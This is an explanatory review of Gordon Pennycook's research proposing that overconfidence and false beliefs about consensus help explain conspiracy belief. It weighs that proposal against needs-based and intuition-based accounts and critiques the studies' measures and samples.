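# Gordon Pennycook's research on overconfidence and conspiracy belief

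## Why people believe conspiracy theories, and what the overconfidence research proposed

Gordon Pennycook is an experimental psychologist at Cornell University who studies why people believe false and unsupported claims. In a series of studies, he, Jabin Binnendyk and David Rand reported that people who believe conspiracy theories tend to overrate their performance on unrelated tests and to overestimate how many others share their beliefs. They proposed that overconfidence is one reason people come to believe conspiracy theories. Psychologists already had two well-developed explanations, one based on people's needs and the other on their reliance on gut feeling.

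A conspiracy theory explains an important event as the secret plot of a powerful and malevolent group. This is roughly the definition in *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories*, a review of the field by Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka (2017). Its examples are the beliefs that global warming is a hoax, held by over a third of Americans, and that Lee Harvey Oswald did not act alone in killing John F. Kennedy, held by over half. A conspiracy theory can be true under this definition. US government doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades in the Tuskegee study, and the CIA drugged people without their knowledge in MKUltra. Most of the research, though, concerns theories that the evidence contradicts, such as the claim that the moon landing was faked.

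Researchers measure conspiracy belief in two ways. Some ask about specific theories, often with the Belief in Conspiracy Theories Inventory, in which people rate 15 theories from completely false to completely true. Others ask about general suspicions, such as whether the government is out to harm the people. The two kinds of score are correlated, but far from perfectly. In Pennycook's studies, a "conspiracy believer" is a participant who rates a given theory as more likely true than false, so the same person can count as a believer for a theory about Kennedy's assassination but not for one about the moon landings.

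### Needs and motives

The dominant explanation is that people adopt conspiracy theories because the theories satisfy psychological motives. Douglas and colleagues sort these motives into three kinds: epistemic (to understand events and feel certain about them), existential (to feel safe and in control), and social (to belong and to think well of oneself and one's group). A frightening event with a dull official explanation frustrates the epistemic and existential motives, and a theory that somebody planned the event gives people an explanation and someone to blame. People whose party has just lost an election can also use such a theory to excuse the loss. Biddlestone, Green and colleagues (2024), in *Reasons to Believe*, add the wish to feel unique, which people can satisfy by believing they know something most others don't.

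Experiments support some of this. In studies that Douglas and colleagues review, people believed more in conspiracy theories after experimenters made them feel unable to control outcomes, and less after experimenters affirmed their sense of control. Ostracism also raised belief.

If people hold a belief because it makes them feel secure or special, as this account proposes, proving it false doesn't remove their reason for holding it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, describe this as the influential view, and they tested it by having a language model answer believers' own arguments. When MIT Sloan announced the work, it put the view more bluntly, as the conclusion that such beliefs are "impervious to facts". Douglas and colleagues also describe a second obstacle to changing believers' minds. Conspirators are supposed to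 hide the evidence, so its absence counts for little, and anyone who debunks the theory may be in on the plot. This obstacle comes from the structure of the theories and would exist even if nobody wanted to believe them.

Biddlestone and colleagues pooled 279 studies with 137,406 participants and found that all three kinds of motive correlate with conspiracy belief. The average correlation was .14 for epistemic motives and .16 for each of the other two. A correlation of .16 accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation in belief between people. The relations were even weaker in experiments, which are best able to show cause, but they did not disappear.

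Albath, Greifeneder and colleagues (2024), in *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?*, analyzed four yearly waves of a New Zealand panel with 55,269 respondents. People whose psychological needs were less satisfied tended to believe more in conspiracies throughout. Within the same person, a small rise in conspiracy belief followed a drop in felt control or belonging, as the needs account predicts. But a rise also followed an increase in the sense that life has meaning, which is the opposite of what the account predicts. The panel measured conspiracy belief with a single question, on whether official versions of major events often hide the truth, so the results concern general suspicion more than belief in any particular theory.

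Conspiracy theories also don't seem to give people what they want from them. In the New Zealand data, rises in conspiracy belief came before falls in people's sense of control, and Douglas and colleagues had already suggested that the theories may be "more appealing than satisfying". This does not refute the account, since people do try remedies that fail, but it weakens the implication about evidence, which depended on the belief benefiting its holder. Douglas and colleagues caution that most of the experiments used students and survey panelists, who are not especially threatened or disadvantaged, and that people already alienated from society may find real belonging among fellow believers.

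### Intuition

The second explanation starts from habits of thought. Psychologists distinguish fast, automatic judgements from slower, effortful ones. Pennycook gave an example in a podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, *Gordon Pennycook on Unthinkingness, Conspiracies, and What to Do About Them* (Carroll, 2025). If a runner passes the person in second place, what place is the runner in now? "First" springs to mind, and many people don't stop to think further. Those who do agree that the answer is second.

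Pennycook did much of the research behind this account. In his best-known early work, he asked people to rate the profundity of sentences that a website had assembled at random from New Age buzzwords, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". Those who relied more on gut feeling rated the sentences as more profound. The work won him an Ig Nobel Prize, an award for research that makes people laugh and then think. He later studied fake news, and told Carroll that reflective people are better at separating true headlines from false ones, whether or not the headlines suit their politics.

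That last result matters for the dispute over the needs account. If people mainly used their reasoning to defend what they wanted to believe, the most reflective people should be especially good at convincing themselves of falsehoods they like. Pennycook did not find this pattern. Carroll suggested that the problem is "unmotivated reasoning", and Pennycook agreed, except in the case of internet trolls and people with something to sell. Pennycook also pointed out that people who believe one conspiracy theory often believe another that contradicts it, which makes more sense if they accept most claims they encounter than if they are protecting a story they cherish.

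The evidence for intuition is also limited. Biddlestone and colleagues cite earlier meta-analyses that put the correlation between thinking style and conspiracy belief at about .15 to .21, barely higher than the correlations for psychological needs. It is even less certain that weak analytic thinking causes conspiracy belief. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, cites a much-quoted 2014 study in support of that claim but notes that later researchers failed to replicate it.

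### Overconfidence as a mechanism

Everyone has mistaken first impressions. Pennycook, Binnendyk and Rand (2022) propose in *Overconfidently conspiratorial* that whether a person goes back and checks one depends largely on whether they suspect they are wrong.

Someone who watches a video arguing that a school shooting was staged may find it convincing. Viewers who are used to being mistaken have a reason to look for the other side, but those who rarely suspect a mistake are likely to accept the weak claim without checking it. They are also less likely to be corrected by other people. If the claim seems obviously true, they assume others agree and don't ask, and when somebody does object, they conclude that the objector is wrong. Pennycook told Carroll that overconfidence is "the mother of all biases" because it keeps people from asking whether they might be wrong. He recalled students taking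 tests full of puzzles like the one about the race who raised a hand to ask why the problems were so easy, just after getting one wrong.

Overconfidence here means overestimation, or believing that one scored higher on a test than one did. Conspiracy believers are, unsurprisingly, sure of their theories. Pennycook and his colleagues asked whether these believers also overrate themselves at tasks unrelated to conspiracies, a general tendency the researchers call dispositional overconfidence.

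Conspiracy believers can be overconfident without being unintelligent. Overestimation is the gap between a person's estimate of their score and their actual score, and a clever person can have a large gap. In practice, overconfidence is hard to separate from low ability, because someone who is bad at arithmetic also lacks the skill to notice their errors, and so looks overconfident on an arithmetic test. To avoid this difficulty, which psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger problem, Pennycook's group devised the Generalized Overconfidence Task, in which people identify nearly unrecognisable images. Everyone is guessing, so a high self-estimate reflects confidence rather than skill.

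The proposal also differs from the idea that people believe conspiracy theories because they want to, since an overconfident believer need not get anything out of the belief. The two explanations differ most clearly over whether believers think their views are common. Someone who holds a theory in order to feel unique should know that few others hold it, whereas an overconfident believer should assume wide agreement. That would be a strong case of the false consensus effect, the common tendency to overestimate how many people share one's beliefs. The explanations differ less clearly over how believers respond to counterevidence. If believers never checked the claim, as opposed to refusing to, good counterevidence might well change their minds, but an overconfident person also has less reason to listen to it.

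Some of the disagreement is about labels. Biddlestone and colleagues count thinking styles among the epistemic motives because these styles serve goals. They also discuss overconfidence under that heading, as a state that may make people less willing to deliberate. Their figure of .14 for epistemic motives therefore includes some of the traits that Pennycook contrasts with motives. The rest of the disagreement is about whether believers hold on to a theory because of what it does for them.

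The overconfidence explanation is closer to the intuition account than to the one based on needs and motives. The abstract of the 2022 preprint lists needs and overreliance on intuition as past work and offers overconfidence as an alternative. The abstract for Pennycook's Caltech talk, *Overconfidently Conspiratorial*, mentions only needs and motives as the older view. By the Carroll interview, he was describing overconfident people as more intuitive and the whole pattern as "unthinkingness". The proposal is probably best read as an addition to the intuition account that explains why some people do not question their intuitions.

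### What other researchers had found

Other researchers had connected overconfidence with conspiracy belief before Pennycook's group did. In *People who overestimate their political knowledge*, Dolan (2018) describes a study in which Joseph Vitriol and Jessecae Marsh asked 394 Americans, before and after the 2016 presidential election, how well they understood six policies. Participants then explained in detail how the policies worked, which tends to expose how little a person knows. Those who overestimated their understanding were more likely to believe conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the US government deliberately created AIDS. The link grew stronger after the election among supporters of Hillary Clinton, who had lost.

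That result is consistent with both explanations. Under the needs account, a threat like losing an election should matter, and here it seems to have mattered most for overconfident people. But Vitriol and Marsh measured confidence about politics and belief in political conspiracies, which are closely related, so their study leaves open whether the overconfidence extends to other subjects.

Bowes and Fazio (2023), in *Are conspiracy theorists inaccurate, unmotivated to be accurate, or both?*, reanalysed five samples totalling 3,056 people, mostly Americans, and found mixed results. People who believed more in conspiracy theories tended to overestimate their scores on an intelligence test, with correlations from .07 to .22 depending on the measure of belief. On two of the five measures, the link disappeared after the researchers controlled for actual scores, which is an example of the Dunning-Kruger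 problem. They found no significant correlation between belief and overestimation on tests of trivia and political knowledge. They suggest that the link may hold only for tests of problem-solving, in which case "dispositional" is too broad a word for this overconfidence.

Bowes and Fazio also asked whether there are different kinds of believers. They imagined one who works hard to be right but is wrong, and another who repeats contradictory theories and does not seem to mind. Pennycook similarly distinguishes the producers of conspiracy theories, who may think too much, from the far more numerous consumers, who watch one video after another until "suddenly the earth is flat". Bowes and Fazio looked for such types using latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by their pattern of scores across many measures.

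The analysis found only one group of believers, about 10 percent of the sample, and one group of non-believers. When Bowes and Fazio looked only at the 178 people with the highest belief scores, a single class again fit the data best.

The believers, however, fit neither caricature. On average they answered about 7 of 16 intelligence questions correctly and thought they had answered about 9, while the non-believers answered about 8 and slightly underestimated their score. The believers were much more dogmatic. Yet they also knew more trivia (9 questions right out of 15, against 7), did no worse on puzzles that reward rethinking a first answer, and rated themselves as more committed to evidence. Bowes and Fazio conclude that believers have a blend of intuitive and rational motives. This supports the motives explanation, since a person who collects facts and values objectivity is not simply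 failing to think. It also fits the overconfidence proposal fairly well, because people who are sure of their own objectivity have little reason to check it. However, the sample held few committed conspiracy theorists, some of whom may not have signed up, and even the believers' average conspiracy belief score was only a little above half of the maximum.

### The eight studies

Pennycook, Binnendyk and Rand posted their overconfidence paper as a preprint on 5 December 2022. *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* published it in May 2025, and Psychologs' *Confidently Wrong* gives the date as 24 May. Binnendyk and Pennycook also wrote an overview of research on intuition and conspiracy belief in 2022. Rand was at MIT's Sloan School of Management when he, Pennycook and Thomas Costello published the AI dialogue experiments in 2024.

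*Overconfidently conspiratorial* reports eight studies with 4,181 US adults. According to Dolan (2025), in *Conspiracy believers tend to overrate their cognitive abilities*, the participants came from online platforms such as MTurk and Prolific, where people complete surveys for pay. In one line of questioning, they took tests of numeracy or perception, estimated their own scores and rated a set of conspiracy theories. In the other, they estimated how many people agreed with them about those theories. According to the paper's abstract, the researchers also measured analytic thinking, narcissism and the need for uniqueness to check whether overconfidence predicted belief beyond these older explanations.

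The design has two limits. People who deeply distrust institutions may not volunteer for university research, so the most committed believers are probably scarce in these samples too. The tests also show only whether overconfidence and conspiracy belief go together, not which comes first. The researchers infer that overconfidence leads to the belief, though Pennycook was cautious about this when he told Dolan that a general tendency to be overconfident "may increase the chances" of someone coming to believe conspiracy theories.

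## Tests of whether conspiracy believers overrate their own abilities

Subtracting a person's real test score from their estimate can misrepresent their confidence. Suppose two people take a six-question arithmetic test and each thinks they got four right. One did get four, but the other got one. Subtraction gives the first person an overconfidence score of 0 and the second a score of 3, although they were equally confident and differed only in how good they were at arithmetic.

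The Dunning-Kruger problem is serious here because conspiracy believers tend to do worse on reasoning tests. Subtracting their actual scores from their estimated scores would make them look overconfident even if they were no surer of themselves than anyone else.

In a Croatian study, *I Did My Own Research*, Vranic, Hromatko and Tonković (2022) asked people to judge whether 16 short arguments were logically valid and then to estimate how many they had judged correctly. The 755 people who finished the survey also rated conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Those who overestimated their scores believed the theories slightly more, with a correlation of .12. But overconfidence also had a correlation of -.57 with the test score. Vranic and colleagues treat this as a sign of the Dunning-Kruger effect, though some of it is arithmetic, because a low score makes the gap between estimate and score bigger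 even among people who pick their estimates at random.

### The image task

Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, describe how the Generalized Overconfidence Task gets around this problem. Participants see a very fuzzy image for a fraction of a second and then choose between two answers, such as a chimpanzee or a baseball player. After ten images, the researchers explain that someone guessing at random would get five right on average, and ask participants how many they got right beyond those five, from 0 to 5.

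The wording of that last question affects how easy the answers are to interpret. In earlier work, the researchers asked for the total number correct, and most people answered zero, although guessing would have gotten them about five. This made it hard to tell whether someone who answered "five" was overconfident or just understood chance.

To get an overconfidence score, the researchers add 5 to the estimate and subtract the actual score. Someone who claims 4 correct answers above chance is claiming 9 in total. If that person got 6, the overconfidence score is 4 + 5 - 6 = 3.

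Participants averaged about 5.9 correct answers, a little better than chance, but they could not tell how well they personally had done. In the first sample, people who gave higher estimates scored slightly lower (r = -.17), and in every later sample estimates and scores were unrelated. Binnendyk and Pennycook therefore recommend using the estimate alone. If differences in score are mostly luck, subtracting the score only adds noise.

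### How well the estimates predict conspiracy belief

In their first study, 302 people from the survey platform Prolific took the image task and two ordinary tests. The Cognitive Reflection Test uses questions with a tempting wrong answer, like Pennycook's puzzle about overtaking the runner in second place. The numeracy test included questions such as how often a die rolled 1,000 times would show an even number. Participants then rated 12 theories from the Belief in Conspiracy Theories Inventory on a nine-point scale. The table gives the correlations with conspiracy belief.

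| Test | Self-estimate | Actual score | Estimate minus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image task | .34 | -.08 | .28 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | -.16 | -.32 | .18 |
| Numeracy test | -.11 | -.24 | .13 |

A correlation of .34 means that differences in self-estimates account for about 12 percent of the differences in conspiracy belief (.34 squared is .116). The correlation is large for this field, where the average correlation between psychological needs and conspiracy belief is around .15. With only 302 people, the estimate is imprecise, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between .23 and .44.

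On the two ordinary tests, however, people who believed more conspiracy theories did not estimate their scores to be higher. If anything, they estimated them to be lower. They came out as overconfident because their actual scores were lower still, which is the Dunning-Kruger problem.

The correlations in the paper can be used to calculate how self-estimates relate to conspiracy belief among people with the same score. This correlation is close to zero on the Cognitive Reflection Test (about -.05) and the numeracy test (about .03), but remains about .33 on the fuzzy image task. A sample of 302 could easily miss a small effect, but in these data almost all the evidence for overconfidence comes from the image task.

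Binnendyk and Pennycook think the ordinary tests are worse measures of a general tendency to be overconfident. They argue that the Cognitive Reflection Test is particularly poor because its tempting wrong answers make even modest people feel sure. On average, participants got 2.8 of the six questions right but thought they had got 4.4. This explanation is reasonable, but if confidence on ordinary reasoning tests has little to do with conspiracy belief after accounting for skill, the researchers need a reason to think that confidence about fuzzy pictures reflects how people judge real claims. They acknowledge that the picture task might measure confidence about perception in particular.

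The researchers tested each overconfidence measure in a separate regression, which shows how well each one predicts belief by itself but not how much the image task adds to the other two.

### Is it a disposition?

Calling overconfidence "dispositional" implies that the same people are overconfident at different times and at different things. The evidence is better for the first.

Binnendyk and Pennycook split the images into two sets and gave people the second set 15 days after the first. In two samples of about 250 and 240 people, the self-estimates from the two sessions correlated at .54 and .53. The actual scores correlated at .05 and .01, as they should if doing well was luck. In one of the samples, participants also rated their confidence after every image, and their average ratings were much more stable across the two sessions, correlating at .77.

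Consistency across tasks is much weaker. Estimates on the image task correlated at .25 with overconfidence on the numeracy test and at .18 with overconfidence on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Correcting for measurement error raises these figures only to .34 and .22. The earlier studies by Pennycook, Binnendyk and Rand found similar correlations between their three kinds of test, from .18 to .39. Binnendyk and Pennycook concede that the correlations are far too low for the three measures to reflect a single trait.

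Other researchers doubt that overconfidence is a general trait. Li, Hale and Moore (2024), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, had people forecast baseball games, solve visual puzzles and guess weights, and tested them again ten months later. They concluded that overestimation is not stable across tasks. When they added the image task to the follow-up, it correlated with the other tasks about as weakly as those did with one another. Another kind of overconfidence, being too certain that one's judgement is accurate, was more consistent, although even that depended on how they asked about it.

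The two groups disagree more about how to label the results than about the results themselves. In both groups' data, overestimation on one task poorly predicts overestimation on another. It is fair to call overconfidence "dispositional" if that means a weak general tendency that shows up most clearly when people have nothing else to base their estimates on, but not if it means that some people are overconfident about everything.

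In a further sample of 499 people, high estimates on the image task correlated with dogmatism (r = .26) and, more weakly, with narcissism (r = .16). They had no significant relation to optimism, so the task is not just measuring optimism. The correlation with a self-reported preference for intuitive thinking was only .13, and there was no correlation with a preference for effortful thinking. This fits somewhat poorly with Pennycook's current description of overconfident people as more intuitive, though people who misjudge their test performance may also misjudge how they think.

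### The 2025 paper

*Overconfidently conspiratorial* reports that conspiracy believers overestimated their performance on both numeracy and perception tests, even after the researchers accounted for actual performance. In the 2024 data, by contrast, the link for numeracy nearly disappeared among people with equal scores. *Overconfidently conspiratorial* drew on an earlier and much larger project, so it may have detected an effect that the 2024 study could not with 302 people. However, its evidence on self-estimates seems to come from only some of its 4,181 participants, since four of its eight studies measured overconfidence, according to the science news site Neuroscience News.

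Analytic thinking is the most important of the three traits that the researchers controlled for. Scores on the image task are close to random, so comparing people with equal scores does not control for their general ability. People who reason poorly might both believe more conspiracy theories and think they did well with the images. But the link between overconfidence and conspiracy belief remained when the researchers held analytic thinking constant, which suggests that poor reasoning is not the whole explanation.

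The other two controls, narcissism and the need for uniqueness, are relevant to the needs-and-motives account. Both were associated with conspiracy belief, but less strongly and less consistently than overconfidence was. Dolan reports that when the researchers analyzed all the traits together, overconfidence on the perception test still predicted belief, but the need for uniqueness no longer did. This counts against the idea that believers are mainly trying to feel special. The controls did not include other motives, such as the wish for control or belonging, so the result provides little evidence about them.

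The link was strongest for the most fringe theories. This fits the proposal, since a person has to skip more checking to accept that the earth is flat than to suspect a second gunman in Dallas. However, careless survey-taking could produce the same pattern. When almost everybody rejects a theory, a few people clicking at random can make up a large share of its apparent believers, and they might also estimate their scores carelessly. To test for this in their own samples, Binnendyk and Pennycook removed people who failed an opening attention check. Across 1,291 participants, they found no significant relation between attention and self-estimates on the image task. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain their result, and it probably does not explain the earlier one either.

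Overconfidence did not predict belief in conspiracies that really happened, such as government surveillance of civil rights leaders and unethical medical experiments. This helps rule out another explanation, that some people just choose high numbers on every scale, because those people would have agreed with the true conspiracies as well as the false ones.

These correlations show that people who believe more tend to give higher estimates of their own scores than people who believe less, but not how overconfident believers are in absolute terms. In the 2024 study, participants on average thought they got about 6.8 images right and actually got 5.9, and their average estimate on the numeracy test was almost exactly right. A believer could be more overconfident than most other participants and still be off by only an image or two.

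### Evidence from other researchers

Two other groups have studied confidence on tasks unrelated to conspiracies. Salvi, Mielicki and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Meta-Reasoning Propositional Confidence in Conspiratorial Beliefs and Socio-Cognitive Polarization*, reanalysed data from 100 Americans who had tried word problems in spring 2020. For each problem, participants saw three words and had to find a fourth that forms a compound or phrase with all of them. For "hound", "pressure" and "shot", the answer is "blood". Half of the problems, such as "cone", "aid" and "preserve", had no answer, and nobody told the participants. Before trying each problem, they had five seconds to say how likely they were to solve it.

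People who expected to solve the impossible problems believed more in COVID-19 conspiracy theories, with a correlation of .38. For the solvable problems, the correlation was .19, which is not statistically significant in a sample this small. As with the fuzzy images, high expectations on the impossible problems cannot reflect an ability to get the answer. Believers also solved fewer of the solvable problems, but this doesn't explain the .38 correlation, which is still about .32 among people who did equally well on those problems, going by the figures in the paper.

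The parallel with the images is imperfect. Participants on average gave the impossible problems lower odds than the real ones, so sensing that a problem has no answer is partly a skill, and believers were worse at it. The analysis was also exploratory.

The second study by Salvi and colleagues adds little to the case for overconfidence. They gave 343 Americans 44 picture puzzles, in which "cycle, cycle, cycle" stands for "tricycle", and counted how often people gave a wrong solution. These errors had a correlation of .24 with conspiracy belief, but people who are bad at the puzzles have more chances to make such errors. Among people who solved the same number of puzzles, the correlation drops to about .06. The puzzles have the same flaw as the arithmetic test.

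Müller and Hartmann (2023), in *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*, asked whether believers are more confident in general or only when they see things that aren't there. Psychology students in Bern recruited the 723 participants from among their friends and relatives. Each participant looked at 200 grainy images, some of which contained a face or a house while the rest were pure noise. Participants said whether they saw anything and then how sure they were.

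People with a stronger general suspicion of secret plots were more confident when they "saw" a face or house in pure noise, but not significantly more confident on images that did contain one. This counts against a general tendency toward overconfidence, which should raise confidence on both kinds of image. Belief in specific COVID-19 theories, which is closer to what Pennycook's group measures, was associated with higher confidence on both.

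For general suspicion, at least, Müller and Hartmann favour the narrower reading that believers trust their automatic pattern detection too much when the evidence is ambiguous. However, a significant effect for one kind of image and not the other doesn't establish that the two effects differ. The effects of belief in this study were also small. Suspicious people did not see significantly more false patterns overall, only in the block where three-quarters of the images really contained something.

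### Conspiracy theories or false beliefs in general?

Most studies in this field ask about false conspiracy theories, so a trait that makes people believe false things will always seem to make them believe conspiracy theories. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* raises this objection to research on thinking style, and the objection applies equally to research on overconfidence.

The article describes an experiment by Frenken, Reusch and Imhoff with invented conspiracies that earlier participants had rated as plausible or implausible. In a plausible one, a shadowy organisation used AI to sway elections. In an implausible one, the government of a made-up country staged a terrorist attack before a vote. People who did worse on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more likely to accept the implausible theories, but test scores were unrelated to whether people accepted the plausible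 ones.

The two sets of theories could have differed in other ways, so the researchers ran a second experiment that varied the evidence for the same theory. Participants read several explanations of an event, one of them a conspiracy, then received new evidence that supported either the conspiracy or another explanation. People who found random New Age sentences profound were more likely to accept the conspiracy when the evidence supported another explanation, but no more likely to when it supported the conspiracy.

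The overconfidence results are similar. People's estimates of their performance on the image task correlated as strongly with finding nonsense sentences profound as with believing conspiracy theories (r = .34 for both). People with high estimates were also worse at telling true headlines from false ones (r = -.28), and more of them claimed to have heard of things the researchers had invented, such as a historical figure called Queen Alberta. Together with the lack of a link to belief in real conspiracies, these results suggest that overconfidence makes people more likely to accept poorly supported claims of many kinds, so the objection seems correct but limited.

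The objection weakens Pennycook's proposal less than one might expect, because a person who doesn't check their first impressions should fall for bad claims whether or not they involve a plot. But it does mean that overconfidence can't explain why people suspect plots in particular, or why somebody comes to believe in a faked moon landing rather than in astrology. Other explanations are still needed for that, and the needs-and-motives account is an obvious candidate.

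The contrast between true and false conspiracies is also affected by what people already know. Many have learned about the Tuskegee study from school or the news, so agreeing that it happened is partly a test of knowledge. If well-informed people tend to be less overconfident, their agreement could hide a link between overconfidence and suspicion. Invented theories avoid this problem, and combining them with the image task would be a better test. The researchers could also control for belief in implausible claims that involve no plot. When Bertlich and Imhoff did this in a study of conspiracy belief and support for democracy, the relationship between the two collapsed.

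### Who took part, and what a correlation can show

Few people in these samples believe much of what the researchers ask about. Only 17 percent of Vranic and colleagues' sample had an average rating above the midpoint of the scale, and Müller and Hartmann describe belief in their sample as low. The correlations therefore depend a good deal on differences between people who firmly reject conspiracy theories and people who reject them less firmly. They do not show whether the same relationship holds among committed believers. Dolan suggests that it may be even stronger among them, but it could also be weaker, since people who have spent years in a movement have reasons for their belief that a casual viewer lacks.

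Other differences between people could also produce the link. In the pooled data from Binnendyk and Pennycook, people who gave high estimates on the image task had less education and were more socially conservative, both of which go with conspiracy belief in some samples. Trust may matter more than either. In the Croatian data, distrust of science correlated at .66 with belief in COVID-19 conspiracies, and the contribution of overconfidence fell by half once the researchers took trust into account. The two measures partly overlap, because someone who thinks scientists invented the pandemic will also say they distrust scientists.

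Conspiracy belief might also increase overconfidence. A person who believes they saw through a lie that fooled almost everyone has some reason to feel perceptive, and might still feel that way when taking a test with fuzzy pictures.

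## Surveys of how many others believers think agree with them

In 1977, the psychologists Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House named the false consensus effect, people's tendency to think their own views and choices are common. In their best-known experiment, they asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising sign, and then to estimate how many other students would agree to do it. Students who agreed thought about 60 percent of others would too, while those who refused thought only about a third would agree.

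Ross and his colleagues compared the two groups' estimates, so they could find a false consensus effect without knowing how many people actually agreed. Pennycook, Binnendyk and Rand had participants rate each conspiracy claim and estimate what percentage of other people agreed with them. The researchers could then also check those estimates against the share of the sample that agreed.

### How far off believers were

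One of the claims was that the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, where a gunman killed 20 children and six adults, was a "false flag", meaning that the government staged it and blamed someone else. According to Slashdot's *Conspiracy Theorists Don't Realize They're On the Fringe*, 8 percent of participants believed this, and those believers estimated that 61 percent of people agreed with them.

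*Overconfidently conspiratorial* reports that a majority of participants believed the conspiracy claims only 12 percent of the time, while believers thought they were in the majority 93 percent of the time. The abstract for Pennycook's Caltech talk of the same name adds that the 12 percent is out of 150 questions, so about 18 claims had majority support. If the 93 percent counts the same questions, believers thought they were in the majority on about 140 of them and were wrong on at least 120.

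Several news reports mistook the 12 percent for the share of people who believe. Dolan wrote in 2025 that 12 percent of participants on average believed the theories, and Slashdot wrote that participants believed the claims 12 percent of the time. Briefly's *Conspiracy theorists are 'massively overconfident', study finds* gets both numbers wrong, saying that only 12 percent of participants believed in conspiracy theories and that these believers assumed 90 percent of others agreed. The 93 percent is how often believers thought they were in the majority, not how large they thought the majority was, so an estimate of 61 percent, as for Sandy Hook, counts.

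The first mistake makes conspiracy belief look rarer than the studies found. If 40 percent of participants had believed each of the 150 claims, no claim would have had majority support, and the figure would have been zero instead of 12 percent.

The researchers also write that believers overestimated agreement more than fourfold. Since they are describing "how much others agree", this figure most plausibly compares the percentage that believers guessed with the percentage who really agreed, averaged over many claims. It can't be the ratio of 93 to 12, which is nearly eight. The average depends heavily on which claims the researchers chose, because a guess can be up to 12.5 times the true percentage when 8 percent of people believe a claim, but at most 2.5 times when 40 percent do. The gap in percentage points, 53 for Sandy Hook, is easier to interpret.

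The true figures come from the researchers' samples, which probably include too few committed believers. If participants were thinking of Americans in general, their estimates may have been somewhat closer to the truth than they look. But Sandy Hook deniers would be a majority only if their real share were more than six times their share in the sample.

An earlier Australian survey found an overestimate about as large as the Sandy Hook one. Barely 5 percent of people denied that the climate was changing, but they thought more than 40 percent of the population shared their view, about eight times the actual figure. The American results stand out because believers so often thought they were the majority.

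### Whether believers mean it

A person who says that most people agree with them may only be insisting that the theory is obviously right, or may be thinking of their friends, who might well agree.

The researchers asked some participants how many counter-partisans, or supporters of the opposing political party, agreed with them. Dolan describes a later study that asked participants to estimate agreement among their political allies and opponents. Conspiracy believers gave somewhat lower estimates for opponents, so they realised that politics makes a difference, but they still greatly overestimated how many agreed. The researchers conclude that believers are "genuinely unaware" that their views are on the fringe.

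The test makes it unlikely that believers were just thinking of their friends. It is weaker evidence against exaggeration, because someone who wants to insist that a theory is obvious can also claim that the other party sees it. Paying people for accurate estimates would test for exaggeration more directly.

The most overconfident believers overestimated agreement the most. The researchers' proposal predicts this, but a habit of picking high numbers could also produce it. The results for real conspiracies are evidence against that explanation, though a better test would be to ask the same people to estimate something neutral, such as the share of Americans who own a dog.

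The results count against the idea that people adopt conspiracy theories to feel unique. Even participants who believed that scientists are hiding the truth about a flat earth thought most people agreed with them. Pennycook told Dolan that the results contradict the common picture of believers as people who realise how unusual their views are and enjoy it.

The Sandy Hook believers thought that a modest majority of people, 61 percent, agreed with them. They could still feel somewhat special by thinking themselves cleverer than the 39 percent they believed had fallen for the official story, but it is hard to feel rare while thinking that most people share your view.

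Other research also suggests that believers care what most people think. *Not that different after all*, a study of environmental behaviour, cites experiments in which a majority's opinion guided people's judgements whether or not they were inclined to believe in conspiracies, although it notes that the need for uniqueness is a reason to expect believers to ignore social norms. It also cites a study in which people were more willing to get vaccinated if they thought those around them approved, and this link was especially strong among people who believed more in conspiracies.

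### Why the estimates are so high

Part of the error may come from how people estimate any percentage they don't know. Their guesses tend to be too close to the middle of the scale, so they overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones. The psychologists David Landy, Brian Guay and Tyler Marghetis argued in 2018 that this explains much of the public's error about the size of minorities, such as immigrants.

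If drift is at work here, people who reject conspiracy theories should overestimate their popularity too, and they probably do. *If they believe, then so shall I* describes three British studies, of 111 students, 177 members of the public and 197 parents, in which participants overall overestimated how much others believed in conspiracy theories. *Misinformation Distorts Perceived Social Consensus, and Interventions Help Correct It* describes experiments with 6,273 Americans, who overestimated how many people believe false statements but not how many believe true ones. Drift could also produce that difference if true statements have more believers, so that the correct estimates for them are already closer to the middle.

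But drift can't explain why believers think they are the majority. A guess that starts at 8 percent and drifts toward 50 might end up at 30 or 40, but it shouldn't pass 50. Random error would push some guesses above 50 percent, but far fewer than 93 percent of them.

Comparing believers' estimates with those of non-believers, as Ross and his colleagues did, shows how much of the error is specific to believers. Suppose non-believers thought that 30 percent of people accept the Sandy Hook theory. Then 22 points of the believers' 53-point error would be an overestimate that both groups share, and the other 31 would be false consensus. The headline figures in *Overconfidently conspiratorial* cover only believers, so they don't separate the two.

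A second explanation is that believers are reasoning sensibly from very little information. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that a person's own opinion is evidence about what other people think, just as a stranger's would be. Suppose someone has no idea how popular a view is and considers every percentage from 0 to 100 equally likely. If they learn that one person, picked at random, holds the view, the rules of probability put their best estimate of its popularity at two-thirds, or one-third if that person rejects it.

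These figures are close to the estimates Ross's students gave, and the Sandy Hook believers' 61 percent is a little below two-thirds. By this standard, the believers' estimate would be reasonable if each of them knew only their own opinion.

Most adults know other people's opinions as well as their own. If the same person learned that ten acquaintances, also picked at random, all rejected the theory, the best estimate would fall to 2 in 13, or about 15 percent. Real acquaintances aren't a random sample, and believers may know more fellow believers than most people do. Even so, 61 percent is hard to defend for someone who has heard much disagreement, so believers either don't hear it or don't take it into account.

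David Rand thinks believers seldom hear disagreement. In *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?*, an episode of the podcast Pioneers of AI, he imagined a man named Bob airing his theories at Thanksgiving dinner. One or two relatives might argue, but most people dislike confrontation, so they say "yeah, all right, whatever, Bob" and change the subject. If Bob is overconfident, he concludes that they agreed with him. The host, Rana el Kaliouby, said she only rolled her eyes when her mother half-believed a story about Bill Gates putting 5G chips in COVID vaccines.

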